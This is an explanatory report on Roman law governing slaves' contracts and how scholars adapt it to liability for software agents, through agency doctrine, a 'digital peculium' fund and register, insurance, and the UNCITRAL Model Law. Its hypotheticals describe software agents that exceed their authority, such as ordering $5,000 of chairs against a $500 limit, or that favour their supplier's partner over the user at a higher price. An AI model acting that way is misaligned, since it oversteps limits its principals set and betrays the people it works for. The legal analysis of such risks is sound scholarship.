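# Roman slave law as a model for software agents: Katz, Chopra and White, and continental writers

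## Slaves in Roman commerce and software that makes contracts

Roman slaves kept shops, ran ships and lent money, although in law they could own nothing and could neither sue nor be sued. At some point between the late third and the early first century BC, Roman magistrates began to give outsiders who had dealt with a slave a way to recover money from the slave's master. Since the 1990s, some legal scholars have used those rules to help work out who is responsible for a contract made by a software agent, a program that makes transactions for someone who does not review each one. The person or company the agent acts for is the principal, and the other party to the deal is the counterparty.

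Neither a Roman slave nor a program has legal personality, which is the capacity to hold rights and duties, own property, and sue or be sued in one's own name. If a deal made through either one goes wrong, the counterparty has to find somebody else to sue.

In *Artificial Agents*, Chopra and White identify three difficulties with contracts made by software. A contract needs two parties, and because a program is not a legal person, only the human or corporate buyer and seller can be those parties. They must agree on terms, but the principal may never have seen the terms of the particular contract. They must also intend to enter into legal relations, and it is hard to attribute that intention to a principal who does not know that the contract exists. The examples are simple ones, such as shopping websites and eBay's automatic bidding, where the user sets a maximum and leaves the program to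 bid. That maximum at least settles the range of possible prices, but the difficulties grow as the program has more freedom to settle terms itself. Chopra and White cite the Roman slave as proof that an agent can bind a principal without being a legal person.

### The slave's position at civil law

Roman law classed slaves as things. Jean-Jacques Aubert, a historian of Roman business who contributed a chapter to du Plessis (2013), *New Frontiers*, summarizes the early rule as allowing a slave to improve the master's position but not to worsen it. Whatever the slave acquired became the master's property, but anything the slave tried to transfer out of that property stayed there. Heine and Quintavalla (2023) explain in *Bridging the accountability gap of artificial intelligence* that the old civil law bound only the people who had made an agreement, so the master was not liable for the slave's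 business contracts. A merchant who sold grain to a slave on credit therefore enriched the master but could not sue anyone for the price. For wrongs such as theft, however, the master had to pay or hand over the slave.

Although Roman law classed slaves as things, they also made contracts. Pelloso (2018), in *Serviles personae in Roman Law*, describes a tablet from London in which a slave named Vegetus, who belonged to a slave of the emperor, buys a slave girl. Other tablets, from the archive of a finance firm at Puteoli on the Bay of Naples, record the dealings of a slave called Hesicus. Acting for his absent master, he lent 10,000 sesterces to a grain dealer, then 3,000 more against a pledge of Alexandrian wheat, and then took over the lease of the warehouse space where the wheat was stored. The other party to that lease was also a slave. Pelloso adds that a grown son still under his father's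 power, even if he was consul, was like a slave in being unable to own property or sue. The Romans accepted that a slave could understand terms and agree to them, and their difficulty was in extending that agreement to someone who owned property.

Each year the praetor, the magistrate in charge of civil litigation, published an edict listing the actions he would allow. Stone, in *An Exceedingly Short Introduction to Roman Law*, describes how praetors used the edict to fill gaps in the civil law without new legislation. Six of these actions let someone who had contracted with a slave sue the master. Later commentators grouped them as the *actiones adiecticiae qualitatis*, which this report calls the remedies against the master. Most of the detail survives in two ancient works. They are Gaius's second-century textbook, cited here from *Gai Institutiones or Institutes of Roman Law*, and the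 Digest, the emperor Justinian's sixth-century collection of extracts from earlier jurists, cited in Scott's English translation, *The Digest or Pandects* (1932). Stone rates Scott's translation below the later one edited by Alan Watson, so it is worth checking against Aubert, who prints the Latin.

### Liability for the whole debt

Under the *actio quod iussu* ("on what he ordered"), the counterparty could recover the full debt if he showed that the master had told him to deal with the slave. Gaius explains at 4.70 that a person who contracts on such an order relies on the master's credit more than on the slave's. At Digest 15.4.1, the jurist Ulpian accepts an order given by letter, by messenger, before a witness or in plain speech, with wording as broad as "Transact what business you desire with my slave Stichus, at my risk" (Scott's translation). It was also enough for the master to sign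 the slave's written contract or ratify the deal afterwards. He could revoke the order until the debt arose, provided he told the counterparty. Heine and Quintavalla present this order as more formal than a business appointment and as typically tied to a single act, which is hard to reconcile with the informal and broadly worded orders Ulpian accepts.

Shipping had its own remedy, the *actio exercitoria*. The operator, meaning whoever took the ship's daily profits as owner or charterer, was liable in full for debts that the captain incurred on the ship's account. Ulpian explains at Digest 14.1.1 that people often have to deal with a captain when the place or time gives them no chance to check his status or character. The operator was liable whether the captain was free, the operator's own slave or somebody else's slave. The counterparty had to show that the contract fell within the purpose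 of the captain's appointment, the *praepositio*. A captain instructed to carry vegetables or hemp did not bind the operator by loading marble. But if the captain installed a deputy, the deputy's contracts bound the operator even if the operator had forbidden that deputy by name. Ulpian's reason was that people who use ships need to be able to trust whoever is in charge.

In Digest 14.1.7, the jurist Africanus considers how much a lender had to check when a ship's captain borrowed money for repairs. The lender had to know that the ship needed the repairs, but did not have to prove that the money was spent on them. He could not recover the full loan from the ship's operator if it was far larger than the repairs required. Someone who lent money for a sail on an island where none was available had not taken enough care.

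The *actio institoria* applied the same rule on land, to the manager of a shop or any other business. The master was liable without limit, but only for the business he had appointed the manager to do. If he had appointed a slave to buy and the slave sold, the sale did not bind him. Masters could narrow the appointment or forbid contracts altogether if they gave public notice. In Scott's translation of Digest 14.3.11, the notice has to hang in front of the shop, in letters legible from the ground, and in Greek or Latin depending on the place. It bound even customers who could not read. But if rain or age destroyed the notice, or the slave took it down to deceive customers, the master was liable. A master who kept changing the restrictions was liable to everyone.

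Aubert stresses that these three remedies were practical because the court only had to answer yes-or-no questions about whether the slave owed the money and whether the deal fit what the master had ordered or appointed him to do. The master also gave his consent at the start, through the order or appointment, so nobody had to establish it again for each contract.

### Liability up to a limit

The other three remedies could be used against masters who had not given such consent, and all of them required valuation. The best known is the *actio de peculio*. A *peculium* was a fund that the master legally owned but left the slave to manage. The jurist Tubero defined it as what the slave keeps apart from the master's accounts, with the master's permission, after deducting whatever the slave owes the master (preserved at Digest 15.1.5.4). It could include land, goods, claims against debtors and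 other slaves with funds of their own. The master could enlarge it or take it back at will, though a judge valuing it would include anything the master had withdrawn in bad faith.

To use this remedy, the counterparty had to prove the slave's contract, that the fund existed, and how large it was. The master did not need to have approved the deal. A shop sign forbidding business with the slave barred the *actio institoria*, as Aubert notes, but not the claim on the *peculium*. The counterparty could recover no more than the fund's value at the time of judgment, and two rules could reduce that amount considerably. First, the master deducted what the slave owed him and other members of his household. Ulpian justified this at Digest 15.1.9 with the fiction that the master, being on the spot, had sued his slave before anyone else did. Second, outside creditors ranked by speed, and at Digest 15.1.10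 Gaius, in Scott's translation, prefers the creditor who first obtains judgment to the one who first began proceedings. Creditors had a year to sue once the slave had died or the master had sold or freed him.

The *actio de in rem verso* made the master liable for what he had gained. The counterparty had to show that what he supplied had gone into the master's affairs, and he recovered that amount in full. Gaius gives an example at 4.72a. A slave borrows 10,000 sesterces, pays 5,000 to one of the master's creditors and spends the rest some other way. The master owes the first 5,000 in full and the remainder only up to the value of the *peculium*. The example combines two claims, which Buckland, in the chapter *The Slave as Man* of *The Roman Law of Slavery*, treats as one action, with the creditor claiming first on the master's benefit and then on the *peculium*. Gaius lists grain for the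 household and repairs to a falling house as benefits. Ulpian did not count stucco decoration that the master had not asked for, but he did count grain that later burned in the master's granary. A lender who simply believed the slave's story about where the money was going bore the loss if the story was false.

The praetor's *actio tributoria* removed the master's privilege of deducting first where the slave traded with goods from the *peculium* and the master knew. According to Ulpian at Digest 14.4.1, knowledge here meant toleration, so the master need not want the business as long as he did not object to it. He then had to share the trading stock and its proceeds with the business creditors in proportion to what each was owed, and he could rank for any debt the slave owed him, whether or not it came from the trade. The master carried out the distribution himself, and if he knowingly paid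 out too little, creditors could bring the action to recover the shortfall.

The jurist Julian gives an example at Digest 14.4.12 in which the stock is worth 30 gold coins, the master has lent 15, and two other creditors have lent 30 between them. The master may keep 10, so if he keeps his full 15, he owes 5 back. Each shop's creditors shared only in that shop's stock, even where one slave ran two shops.

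### A worked example

Suppose a slave who deals in grain has a *peculium* of 1,000 sesterces, all of it trading stock. He owes his master 300 and a supplier 1,200 for grain bought on credit. He sent 200 sesterces' worth of that grain to feed his master's household.

| Remedy | Calculation | Supplier recovers |
|---|---|---|
| *De peculio* alone | 1,000 − 300 | 700 |
| *Tributoria* | 1,200 × (1,000 ÷ 1,500) | 800 |
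| *De in rem verso* with *de peculio* | 200 + 700 | 900 |
| *Institoria* | the whole debt | 1,200 |

In the first line, the master takes his 300 before the supplier gets anything. In the second, the claims total 1,500 and the stock is worth only 1,000, so each side receives two thirds of its claim, 800 for the supplier and 200 for the master. The third line follows the order Gaius prescribes, with the benefit first and the fund second.

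The 900 needs qualifying, because at Digest 15.3.10.7 Ulpian allows only part of a similar claim. A slave who already owes his master 30 borrows 40 and spends it on the master's business, and the lender can claim 10, since the rest offsets the slave's own debt. By that reasoning the 200 worth of grain is not a separate claim. It should, however, cut the slave's debt to the master from 300 to 100, which leaves 900 in the fund for the supplier. This last step is an inference from Ulpian's remark at Digest 15.1.7.6 that a *peculium* includes what the master owes the slave for money spent on his affairs. If a judge reduced the master's claim in the same way under the *actio tributoria*, the supplier's share would rise to about 923, making that the better remedy. The choice mattered because a creditor who sued for a debt under one remedy could not then fall back on the other.

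The 1,200 applies only if the master had appointed the slave to buy grain. Gaius says at 4.74 that no creditor would then be foolish enough to claim against the fund instead. Much of a master's liability therefore depended on how he set up the business, and a supplier who did not know the arrangement could not know what his claim was worth.

Someone contracting with a slave could not easily find out what the slave's *peculium* contained, and Aubert doubts that anyone except the slave knew precisely. The limited remedies depended on account books, which no known rule obliged master or slave to keep, and the fund could shrink between contract and judgment. Aubert even calls the *actio de peculio* impractical.

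### The modern authors in order

Chopra and White published their paper in 2004 and a book, *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents*, in 2011. In 2008, the English technology lawyer Andrew Katz proposed a register of software agents and borrowed the Roman master's option of handing over a slave who had done wrong. The Italian legal philosopher Ugo Pagallo developed the idea of a "digital *peculium*" in *The Laws of Robots* (2013). In the second half of the 2010s, Jan-Erik Schirmer and Gunther Teubner, both writing in Germany, turned to partial legal capacity, a status that carries some rights or powers without full legal personality. In a 2023 article, Heine and Quintavalla applied all six remedies to AI and discussed the dispute over the order in which the praetors introduced them.

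## Agency without personhood

Wein (1992) compared machines with Roman slaves in *The Responsibility of Intelligent Artifacts*, at a time when disputes over machines typically involved bank cash dispensers. In one New York case, Citibank's computer recorded withdrawals of $800 on two afternoons when the customer was at work, according to her employer. The judge believed the customer. Wein noticed that liability sometimes differed depending on whether a machine or a human clerk did a job. He proposed treating such machines as "incomplete" legal persons, with duties but no rights.

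Wein was interested in the Roman rules on wrongs, which required a master to hand over a slave who had injured someone or, later, to pay compensation instead. Wein traces this duty to ownership, since people answer for damage done by their property. Employees are not property, so courts needed another reason to make employers pay for their employees' wrongs, and they chose the employer's ability to pay. Wein describes automation as "slavery flourishing anew, without moral qualm". Once a machine replaces the employee, the older reason, ownership, applies again.

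This reasoning applies when a machine hurts someone, but it does not settle whether a machine's order for goods makes a contract, because owning a thing does not normally give it the power to make promises for its owner. The reasoning is also in tension with Wein's own proposal, since there is little need to give a machine duties of its own if its owner already answers for it as property.

### Kerr's electronic slave

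Ian Kerr, a Canadian law professor, turned to contracts in 1999, when legislators were drafting statutes on electronic commerce. Most of the drafts attributed whatever a computer sent to the person using it. Kerr saw reliance as a sound reason for this rule. A contract normally binds someone who signs it without reading it, because other people rely on the signature, and a person who sets a program to work invites the same reliance. The rule also puts the risk on the person best able to control it, who then has a reason to monitor the program.

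Kerr worried about programs that have to balance several aims. A factory's purchasing system, for example, might have to keep supplies up, keep warehouse stock down and favor certain suppliers. Sooner or later it would make an offer that followed logically from its settings but that nobody at the factory would have approved, and a supplier who knew this could accept at once. Under the draft statutes the offer counted as the factory's own act, so, on Kerr's reading, the factory could not plead mistake unless the law recognized the program as an intermediary.

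Kerr used the Roman slave to show that lawyers had a third choice besides treating a program as an instrument or making it a legal person. The Romans gave slaves no legal personality but wrote special rules on when a master was liable for their contracts. Kerr suggested that legislators do the same for software agents. The purpose was to release users from liability in some circumstances, and the program did not need rights or duties for that.

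Kerr also finds a warning in Roman law. In Kerr's account, a slave's contract bound the other party, but it bound the master only if he had authorized it beforehand. A cunning master could send a slave out with no particular instructions, keep the good bargains and disown the bad ones, though Kerr concedes there is no evidence that this was an established practice. The account also omits the *actio de peculio* and the *actio de in rem verso*, which made a master liable even without authorization. Under these actions, the master could have avoided only the part of the debt that exceeded the slave's fund and the master's own gain combined.

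Kerr took the detailed rules from modern agency law, but borrowed only the part that governs the principal's dealings with outsiders. Kerr left out the duties an agent owes the principal, since a program cannot owe any. The principal only had to be willing to let the agent change the principal's legal position. The agent need not agree or even know, and the common law already lets a child make contracts for an adult that the child could not make for itself. Because agency law applies only to legal persons, Kerr thought a statute would have to deem programs to be agents for this purpose.

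The program's authority would then limit the principal's liability. Authority is actual if the principal has consented to it, and apparent if the principal's words or conduct have led the counterparty to believe it exists. A principal could also ratify an unauthorized contract afterwards, unless the counterparty had not known there was a principal. Kerr expected this exception to encourage businesses to tell customers when they were dealing with a program.

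Because people programmed these devices, Kerr thought that, for the moment at least, their instructions would never be ambiguous. That assumption is now out of date. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, discusses a user who tells a software agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months, without naming the platform or the kinds of transaction the agent may enter. Kerr did foresee part of the difficulty, asking whether a program with authority to buy shares could also open a line of credit to pay for them.

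### Chopra and White's five solutions

The 2004 paper by Chopra and White sets out five ways to explain why a contract binds a principal who never saw its terms. The simplest treats the software agent as a tool, so everything it does, even by mistake, counts as the principal's act. Most proposed legislation took this approach, which is stricter than the rule for human agents. Chopra and White expected it to become less realistic as programs gained autonomy, and thought it could be unjust and inefficient to hold principals liable for erratic behavior.

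Two of the other solutions come from ordinary contract law. A business that runs a selling program might, like the owner of a vending machine, be making an offer to the whole world, which customers accept by using the program. Or a court could apply the objective theory of intention, dominant in the United States, which requires only that the counterparty had reason to believe the principal meant to agree. Critics replied that neither solution works once the program sets the terms itself, because people cannot assent to terms they do not know about and cannot predict.

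Chopra and White answer that being autonomous is different from being unpredictable. A good employee makes decisions without consulting the employer and still stays within well-understood limits, and a program can do the same. In their view, both doctrines stop applying only when the program behaves so erratically that a reasonable counterparty would not think the principal had agreed.

The fourth solution is the one they connect with Rome. The software agent becomes a legal agent without becoming a person, and its authority covers the contracts that it has both the permission and the means to conclude. They defend this against four objections:

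- *A program is not a person, so it cannot consent.* Roman slaves were not persons either, and they made contracts for their masters.
- *A program lacks the intellect to exchange promises.* A shopping website does the work of a telephone clerk, and more reliably. Courts can judge such a system only by what it does, and if it sends the right confirmation and updates the right records, that should be enough.
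- *Agency requires a contract between principal and agent.* Some legal systems do require one, but in Anglo-American law the principal's willingness is sufficient.
- *An agent must be of sound mind.* Here they give ground. An agent has to understand the nature of the act it performs, and they accept that this doctrine would need adapting for programs without human-like intelligence.

Making the program a legal person is the last and most radical solution. A counterparty could then sue the program itself for acting without authority, but Chopra and White think this is a small gain because people seldom rely on that claim against human agents. It is also unclear whether many copies of a program working together would be one person or several, and where a program would get the assets to pay a judgment.

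### An agent that overspends

Suppose a company authorizes a software agent to spend $500 on office chairs, and the agent orders $5,000 worth. If the order binds the company, it has to pay for chairs it did not want. Otherwise, the seller loses the sale and whatever he spent on filling the order. The table applies the 2004 paper's risk allocation to this case. It divides the cases where the seller could not tell that the agent had exceeded its limit into two groups, because apparent authority depends on what the principal did as well as on what the seller believed.

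| Treatment | Seller knew, or should have known, of the limit | Limit hidden; company made the agent look authorized | Limit hidden; company did nothing to suggest authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | Company, unless courts add a test of reasonableness | Company | Company |
| Slave | Seller | Company | Seller |
| Person | Seller | Company | Seller, who can sue the agent |

If the program is treated strictly as a tool, even a seller who had read the company's spending limit could enforce the order. That is hard to defend, and Chopra and White accept that courts might add a requirement of reasonableness. The company might still recover its loss from the program's designer, under a contract between them or under product liability law.

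If the agent counts as a slave and the order falls outside both its actual and its apparent authority, the company can disclaim the order. The seller presumably cannot insist on selling $500 worth of chairs instead, since nobody agreed to that sale. He has no claim against the program, because it is not a person, though he too might have one against its designer. Treating the program as a person adds a claim against it. Chopra and White describe this claim as a right of the innocent third party, so a seller who knew about the limit would not have it, and any other seller could recover no more than the program owns.

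How often the last column would apply depends on what counts as suggesting authority. A company that gives a program its payment details and uses it to buy things has arguably suggested to every seller that the program is authorized to spend. If courts took that view, the last column would almost never apply, and treating the program as a tool or as a slave would lead to different results only where the seller had reason to know of the limit.

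The "slave" row is harsher on sellers than Roman law was. Even if a master had posted a notice of the limit, the seller could still have claimed against the slave's *peculium* and anything the master had gained. If the master had not disclosed the limit, he would probably have been liable for the whole price when a slave he had appointed to buy exceeded it. Chopra and White adopt the slave's power to bind a master but omit the *peculium*, the fund that protected outsiders when a slave exceeded his limit.

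### How much the slave example proves

The Roman example answers the objection about consent. One functioning legal system in which non-persons bound persons is enough to refute the claim that only a person can bind another person. But the example does not show that courts can already treat programs as agents. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential 2006 summary of American common law, defines agency as a relationship between persons. A comment in it, which Kolt quotes, rules out computer programs as principals or agents and describes them as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", though it qualifies this with "At present". Roman practice shows that lawmakers could choose a different rule.

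The Roman example does not help with the requirement of a sound mind. A slave who bought grain on credit understood what a debt was but lacked legal status, whereas a program lacks legal status and may also lack understanding. Chopra and White could extend their argument about the telephone clerk to say that a court can require no understanding beyond competent performance. That may be right, but the argument does not depend on Roman law. It is more plausible for current software agents, which interpret instructions in ordinary language, than it was for the shopping websites of 2004. Even so, according to Kolt, how to establish what a software agent "knows" is an open scientific question.

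Roman law also bound the principal differently from modern agency law, under which an authorized contract normally gives the principal both the rights and the duties. A Roman master acquired whatever his slave acquired, but he was liable only if the counterparty could bring the case under one of the six remedies. Heine and Quintavalla call this "indirect agency", which is more accurate than saying that slaves had a general capacity to contract for their masters. The Roman precedent therefore supports Kerr's suggestion that legislators write special liability rules for software agents better than it supports applying the whole law of agency to them.

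Chopra and White continued with the agency solution in an article in the 2009 volume of a University of Illinois law journal, and then in their 2011 book, *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents*. Chopra's *The Law of Artificial Agents* describes the book's aim as a theory of legal agency "with or without legal personality". The book accordingly evaluates agency doctrine for contracts and again for torts, and discusses dependent and independent legal personality separately. Kolt reports their suggestion that programs could count as "constructive agents", and cites them for the idea that the case for applying agency law gets stronger as a program becomes more autonomous.

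According to Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Chopra and White's book also concludes that the law will need to embrace personhood as software agents become more independent. Chopra and White were more cautious in 2004. They expected the law to keep treating software agents as tools for some time and thought it might later treat them by analogy with slaves, and then as persons, but they did not think contracts alone gave enough reason to grant personhood.

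### Agency law as a guide

The recent writers are less willing to apply agency law directly. Kolt uses it as an "analytic lens" for finding problems with software agents and does not examine whether it legally governs them. He reports an apparent consensus that software cannot be an agent under the common law, though scholars have argued both sides.

Kerr wanted authority to limit the user's liability, but some of the opponents object to that limit. Simon Chesterman, whom Kolt quotes, objects that agency law stops being useful where software becomes most autonomous and opaque, because a principal is not liable for acts beyond the agent's authority. Matthew Oliver makes a similar point about torts, arguing that users could escape liability by failing to control their programs, because a principal's liability for an agent's wrongs depends on how much control the principal has.

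The disagreement is over who should pay for erratic behavior. Chopra and White had already said that the choice between their five solutions depends on this question, which they left to economists. For harm caused by software agents, Kolt would consider which of the designer, the deployer and the user could have prevented the harm, and which can afford to compensate for it. He also points to a rule in the *Restatement* that makes a principal liable for negligence in selecting, training or supervising an agent. A similar rule for software could make a company liable for giving an untested program an unlimited payment card, even if the program then exceeded its authority.

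Desai and Riedl also use agency law only by analogy, as a list of harms to avoid and goals to meet, and look to software engineering for solutions. They criticize Kolt for concentrating on harm to principals when agency law also protects the outsiders who deal with agents. Much of their solution relies on application programming interfaces, through which one program requests services from another. In the overspending case, a payment interface could reject any order above $500. The legal question would then arise only if that check was missing or failed.

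Desai and Riedl are wary of personhood because a company could use it as a liability shield. In 2022 an Air Canada chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could have a discount. The airline refused to honor it and suggested before a Canadian tribunal that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected the argument in 2024. But Desai and Riedl also mention a chief executive who honored the prices that the company's customer-service software had misquoted.

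Limits on an agent's authority do not protect the principal when the agent stays within them but acts in someone else's interest. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) gives the example of a user who wants an item for less than $500. The software agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and buys it at $450 because the company behind the agent has a deal with that seller. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty. The purchase is authorized, so the contract binds the user, and under Kerr's scheme the program owes the user no duties. Any claim would have to be against the company that supplied the program.

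### The UNCITRAL rule

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. It has no force until a state enacts it, but in December 2024 the General Assembly recommended that all states consider it. Under Article 7, the parties can agree on how to attribute an automated system's actions. If they have not, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system to carry it out, and an unexpected outcome is not by itself a reason to deny that attribution. In the official guide, UNCITRAL (2025) describes automated systems as tools "with no independent will or legal personality".

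Attribution under Article 7 identifies the person behind an action, and other law determines the consequences. Kerr complained in 1999 that the draft statutes had no principle limiting what they attributed to users. Article 8 of the new Model Law, which is optional for states, provides one. Under it, a party cannot rely on an automated action if the other side could not reasonably have expected it and the relying party knew, or should have known, that the other side did not expect it. The parties can agree otherwise, and the guide mentions trading platforms whose rules reverse erroneous transactions.

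In the case of the chairs, Article 7 attributes the $5,000 order to the company. If the seller had no reason to suspect anything, Article 8 does not help the company, even if the company did nothing to make the agent look authorized. This matches the tool treatment and differs from the slave treatment in the last column of the table. If the seller knew about the limit, he cannot rely on the order unless the company could reasonably have expected the agent to overspend. A company that had watched the same agent overspend the week before could reasonably have expected it to happen again, and would have to use the ordinary law of mistake to avoid the contract.

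## A separate fund for each agent

Katz (2008), in *Intelligent Agents and Internet Commerce in Ancient Rome*, builds his proposal on the *peculium*, the part of the Roman model that Chopra and White left out. He assumes that somebody is liable on a software agent's contracts, and asks who that should be and whether the liability should have a limit.

### Why the owner should not answer for everything

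The obvious rule makes an agent's owner liable for everything it does. Katz thinks this works for a single-purpose program that one company tightly controls, but he expects trouble once agents have more freedom and trade with each other. Even identifying the owner may be hard. Some eBay users, for example, pay for a "sniping" service, whose program instructs eBay's own bidding program to bid in the last moments of an auction. The rule also means that if a programming error makes an agent overpay wildly, sellers can collect the inflated price even when they should have noticed that something was wrong. Katz's example of this was hypothetical, but *Autonomous Intelligent Agents and the Roman Law of Slavery* (Katz and MacDonald, 2020) describes competing programs on Amazon that drove ordinary second-hand books up to ridiculous prices.

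Traders can avoid the problem by forming a club, such as an exchange, whose members sign a framework agreement that settles in advance who bears which loss. Katz knew such agreements from practice. A pension fund and a bank sign a master agreement on currency trades, and an investment manager then triggers each trade by sending the bank a notice. Acting for managers, Katz had argued, with varying success, that the manager is not a legal agent and merely sends a notice the contract provides for. A computer could send the same notice. If a shareholder tells a broker to sell a stock when it drops below 80p, and the broker's *Financial Times* data feed shows 79p, nobody would call the newspaper the shareholder's agent.

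Katz calls this arrangement a "walled garden" and objects that it keeps markets small. The number of possible trading pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of traders. Two separate clubs of 50 members allow 2,450 pairs in total, while a single market of 100 allows 4,950. Katz and MacDonald add that a trader cannot always link two clubs, because the clubs' terms may conflict. They contrast this with a customer who buys a washing machine from a shop. The customer and the shop have never dealt with each other, but the general law of contract and property supplies the rules they need. Katz wanted similar general rules for software agents.

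### How the register works

Everyone in Rome could find out whether a trader was slave or free, but a seller on the internet may not know who or what is on the other side of the deal. Katz would therefore start by identifying each agent with a digital certificate, using the systems that already authenticate parties online. Registration would be voluntary. Someone who runs an unregistered agent would remain subject to the general law, which Katz expects to hold him strictly liable for everything the agent does.

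An owner who does register must set aside a fund. The register lists the owner and the financial institution behind the fund, such as an insurer. It also lists the size of the fund and its contingent liabilities, meaning the amounts it may still have to pay on open deals. Katz compares this to British vehicle records, which connect each car to its insurance and roadworthiness test.

For every deal, the parties agree on a maximum exposure, and the register reserves that amount. Katz considers this the most difficult part, because the register has to change with each transaction. The register also needs a way to remove old entries. A reservation could lapse when the time limit for claims runs out, or both sides could release it early by declaring themselves satisfied, much as eBay users rate each other.

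In return, the owner's liability is limited to the fund. Katz likens this to the limited liability that companies receive in exchange for fees and disclosure, but his scheme needs far fewer rules than company law. The agent's income and spending belong to the owner, so the agent needs no accounts of its own, and there are no shareholders to protect. He would lift the limit for fraud and for dangerous goods that kill or injure someone, but he calls these only the "obvious" exceptions, which leaves room for others.

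### Three deals on one fund

Suppose a registered agent has a fund of 10,000, and two open deals reserve 4,000 and 3,000 of it. A supplier who wants cover of 5,000 for a third deal looks the agent up and finds only 3,000 free. He can make the deal smaller, carry 2,000 of the risk himself, ask the owner to add to the fund, or wait.

The supplier waits, and both parties to the first deal report that they are satisfied. The register deletes the 4,000 reservation, which leaves 7,000 free, and the supplier gets his 5,000. If the first deal had ended in a successful claim for 4,000, he would have gained nothing by waiting, because the payment would have taken from the fund the same 4,000 that had been reserved.

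| Position | Fund | Reserved | Free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two deals open | 10,000 | 7,000 | 3,000 |
| First deal cleared without a claim | 10,000 | 3,000 | 7,000 |
| Third deal then added | 10,000 | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Alternative: first deal ends in a 4,000 payment | 6,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |

Suppose a fault makes the agent order 50,000 worth of goods from this supplier, although the agreed maximum was 5,000. Katz's outline leaves open whether that maximum caps the supplier's claim or only guarantees him that much. If it is a cap, the owner owes him 5,000. If it is only a guarantee, he could also claim the 2,000 that is still free and recover 7,000. Either way, the owner's total losses on all three deals cannot exceed 10,000. Without registration, the owner would owe this one supplier 50,000 under strict liability, unless the law gave him a defense against a supplier who should have known that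 the agent had exceeded its authority.

A Roman creditor could rarely find out what a slave's fund contained, and might lose the fund to another creditor who obtained judgment first. Under Katz's scheme, the supplier knows more about the fund, and a reservation protects the supplier from later creditors.

But if the supplier delivers all the goods and the owner keeps them, the cap would give the owner 50,000 worth of goods for a fraction of the price. In Rome the fund was only one of six remedies, and a creditor could also recover what the master had gained. Katz mentions that rule in his account of Roman law but does not include it in his scheme.

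### From deposit to insurance

Katz combined two older ideas for backing the fund. The Italian legal scholar Giovanni Sartor had proposed a deposit to cover the agent's liabilities, and the American lawyer Curtis Karnow had proposed insurance. Waleed Al-Majid had discussed both ideas in a 2007 conference paper. A deposit reassures counterparties, but it is expensive because the money sits idle.

Karnow's *Liability for Distributed Artificial Intelligences* (1996) is more about accidents than contracts. In one of his examples, an air traffic system made up of many interacting programs sends an aircraft into a mountain. Courts usually choose among the causes of an accident by asking what a reasonable person should have foreseen. Karnow thought they could not do this when programs by many different authors interact in ways nobody can trace.

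Under Karnow's "Turing Registry", a developer would submit an agent for testing and pay a premium that rose with its intelligence, which for Karnow included how many different settings it could handle. For an agent that books travel, the testers might ask whether it could reach systems outside the travel business and how well it responded to remote instructions. The registry would then put an encrypted certificate into the program, and airlines and hotels would admit only certified agents. If such an agent blocked out five floors of a hotel over Christmas as a precaution, the registry would compensate the hotel once it had established that a certified agent was involved, regardless of who was at fault. Karnow allowed for limits on the payout per agent, per site or per event.

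In Katz's scheme, the institution first asks for the whole fund in cash. Once it has assessed the agent's risk, it lets the owner replace part of the deposit with insurance for an annual fee. An owner with a fund of 10,000 might deposit all of it in the first year, then keep 4,000 on deposit and pay a fee on the other 6,000. Counterparties would see a fund of 10,000 throughout. This makes the scheme cheaper for owners whose agents behave well and gives the institution a reason to find out which ones do.

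Karnow also thought software was hard to certify, and compared the task to "nailing Jell-O to the wall". Programs modify themselves and send parts of themselves elsewhere, so the code that causes the damage may differ from the code the registry tested. Katz notes that programs can reproduce but does not say whether a copy shares the original's fund. This seems manageable for contract debts, since the register could require every copy to reserve money through the same entry. The problem is harder for the insurer, which may have set its premium for a program that has since changed.

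Katz discusses accidents only in a footnote on noxal surrender, in which an owner handed over a slave who had done wrong. He sees it as a rough form of limited liability, although the slave's value had nothing to do with the size of the harm. He speculates that a person harmed by a robot might have the right to take ownership of it. An expensive machine could be worth something to the victim, but the owner of a program could hand over a copy and keep using the original.

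### Pagallo's digital *peculium*

Pagallo's 2013 book, *The Laws of Robots*, made the idea better known. Özbay (2021), in *Dijital Peculium Kavramı*, a Turkish study of the concept, summarizes Pagallo's aim as limiting the liability of people who use robots while guaranteeing that the other party is paid. Pagallo focuses less than Katz on how a register would work and more on showing that the law can hold robots to account without making them persons. Pagallo (2018), in *Vital, Sophia, and Co*, lists registers, insurance and a modern *peculium* as ways to do this. He complains that scholars who think accountability requires personhood are confusing two different things.

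Pagallo would also extend the fund to accidents. Özbay reports that Pagallo suggests compulsory insurance, as for cars, with liability capped at the fund plus the insurance. This goes further than Katz and is harder to justify. A supplier can check the register and decline the deal, but a pedestrian knocked down by a delivery robot had no such choice, and a cap could leave them with unpaid medical bills. Katz at least makes an exception for death and injury, though it covers only dangerous goods.

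Katz later used the term himself in a slide presentation, *AI Licensing and Contracts* (Katz 2019). It describes the digital *peculium* as a "special set of rules" on liability for agents in commercial transactions, and its main parts are an authenticated identity and an insurance scheme. The 2020 chapter with MacDonald keeps most of the 2008 mechanisms. According to Özbay, the certificate is still optional, the owner of an uncertified agent is liable for every transaction, and the register shows the fund and its possible liabilities, with support from an institution such as an insurer.

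The main change is in the argument for the scheme. Katz and MacDonald distinguish between programs that work on one site, programs that deal with several, and agents that learn and act with real discretion. They argue that a tool that sends buy and sell orders under a framework agreement raises few new problems. The fund is for agents that contract with strangers and whose decisions may replace the owner's intentions altogether.

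### Izumo's taxi

The Japanese legal scholar Takashi Izumo worked out in more detail how a counterparty would use such a fund. Izumo's *Digital Specific Property of Robots* (2018) compares the Roman rules with possible rules for an autonomous taxi, and *A Study on Digital Specific Property* (2019) develops the example. James owns a taxi called Nex, which drives itself to Emily's garage when it detects a fault. It arrives with a dented bumper, and the repair will cost $1,000. Emily must decide whether to go ahead without asking James.

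A standing contract between them might allow cheap repairs without permission, but whether $1,000 is cheap depends on James's plans, since he may be about to scrap the car. If Emily has to call him each time, there is little point in having the taxi drive itself to the garage.

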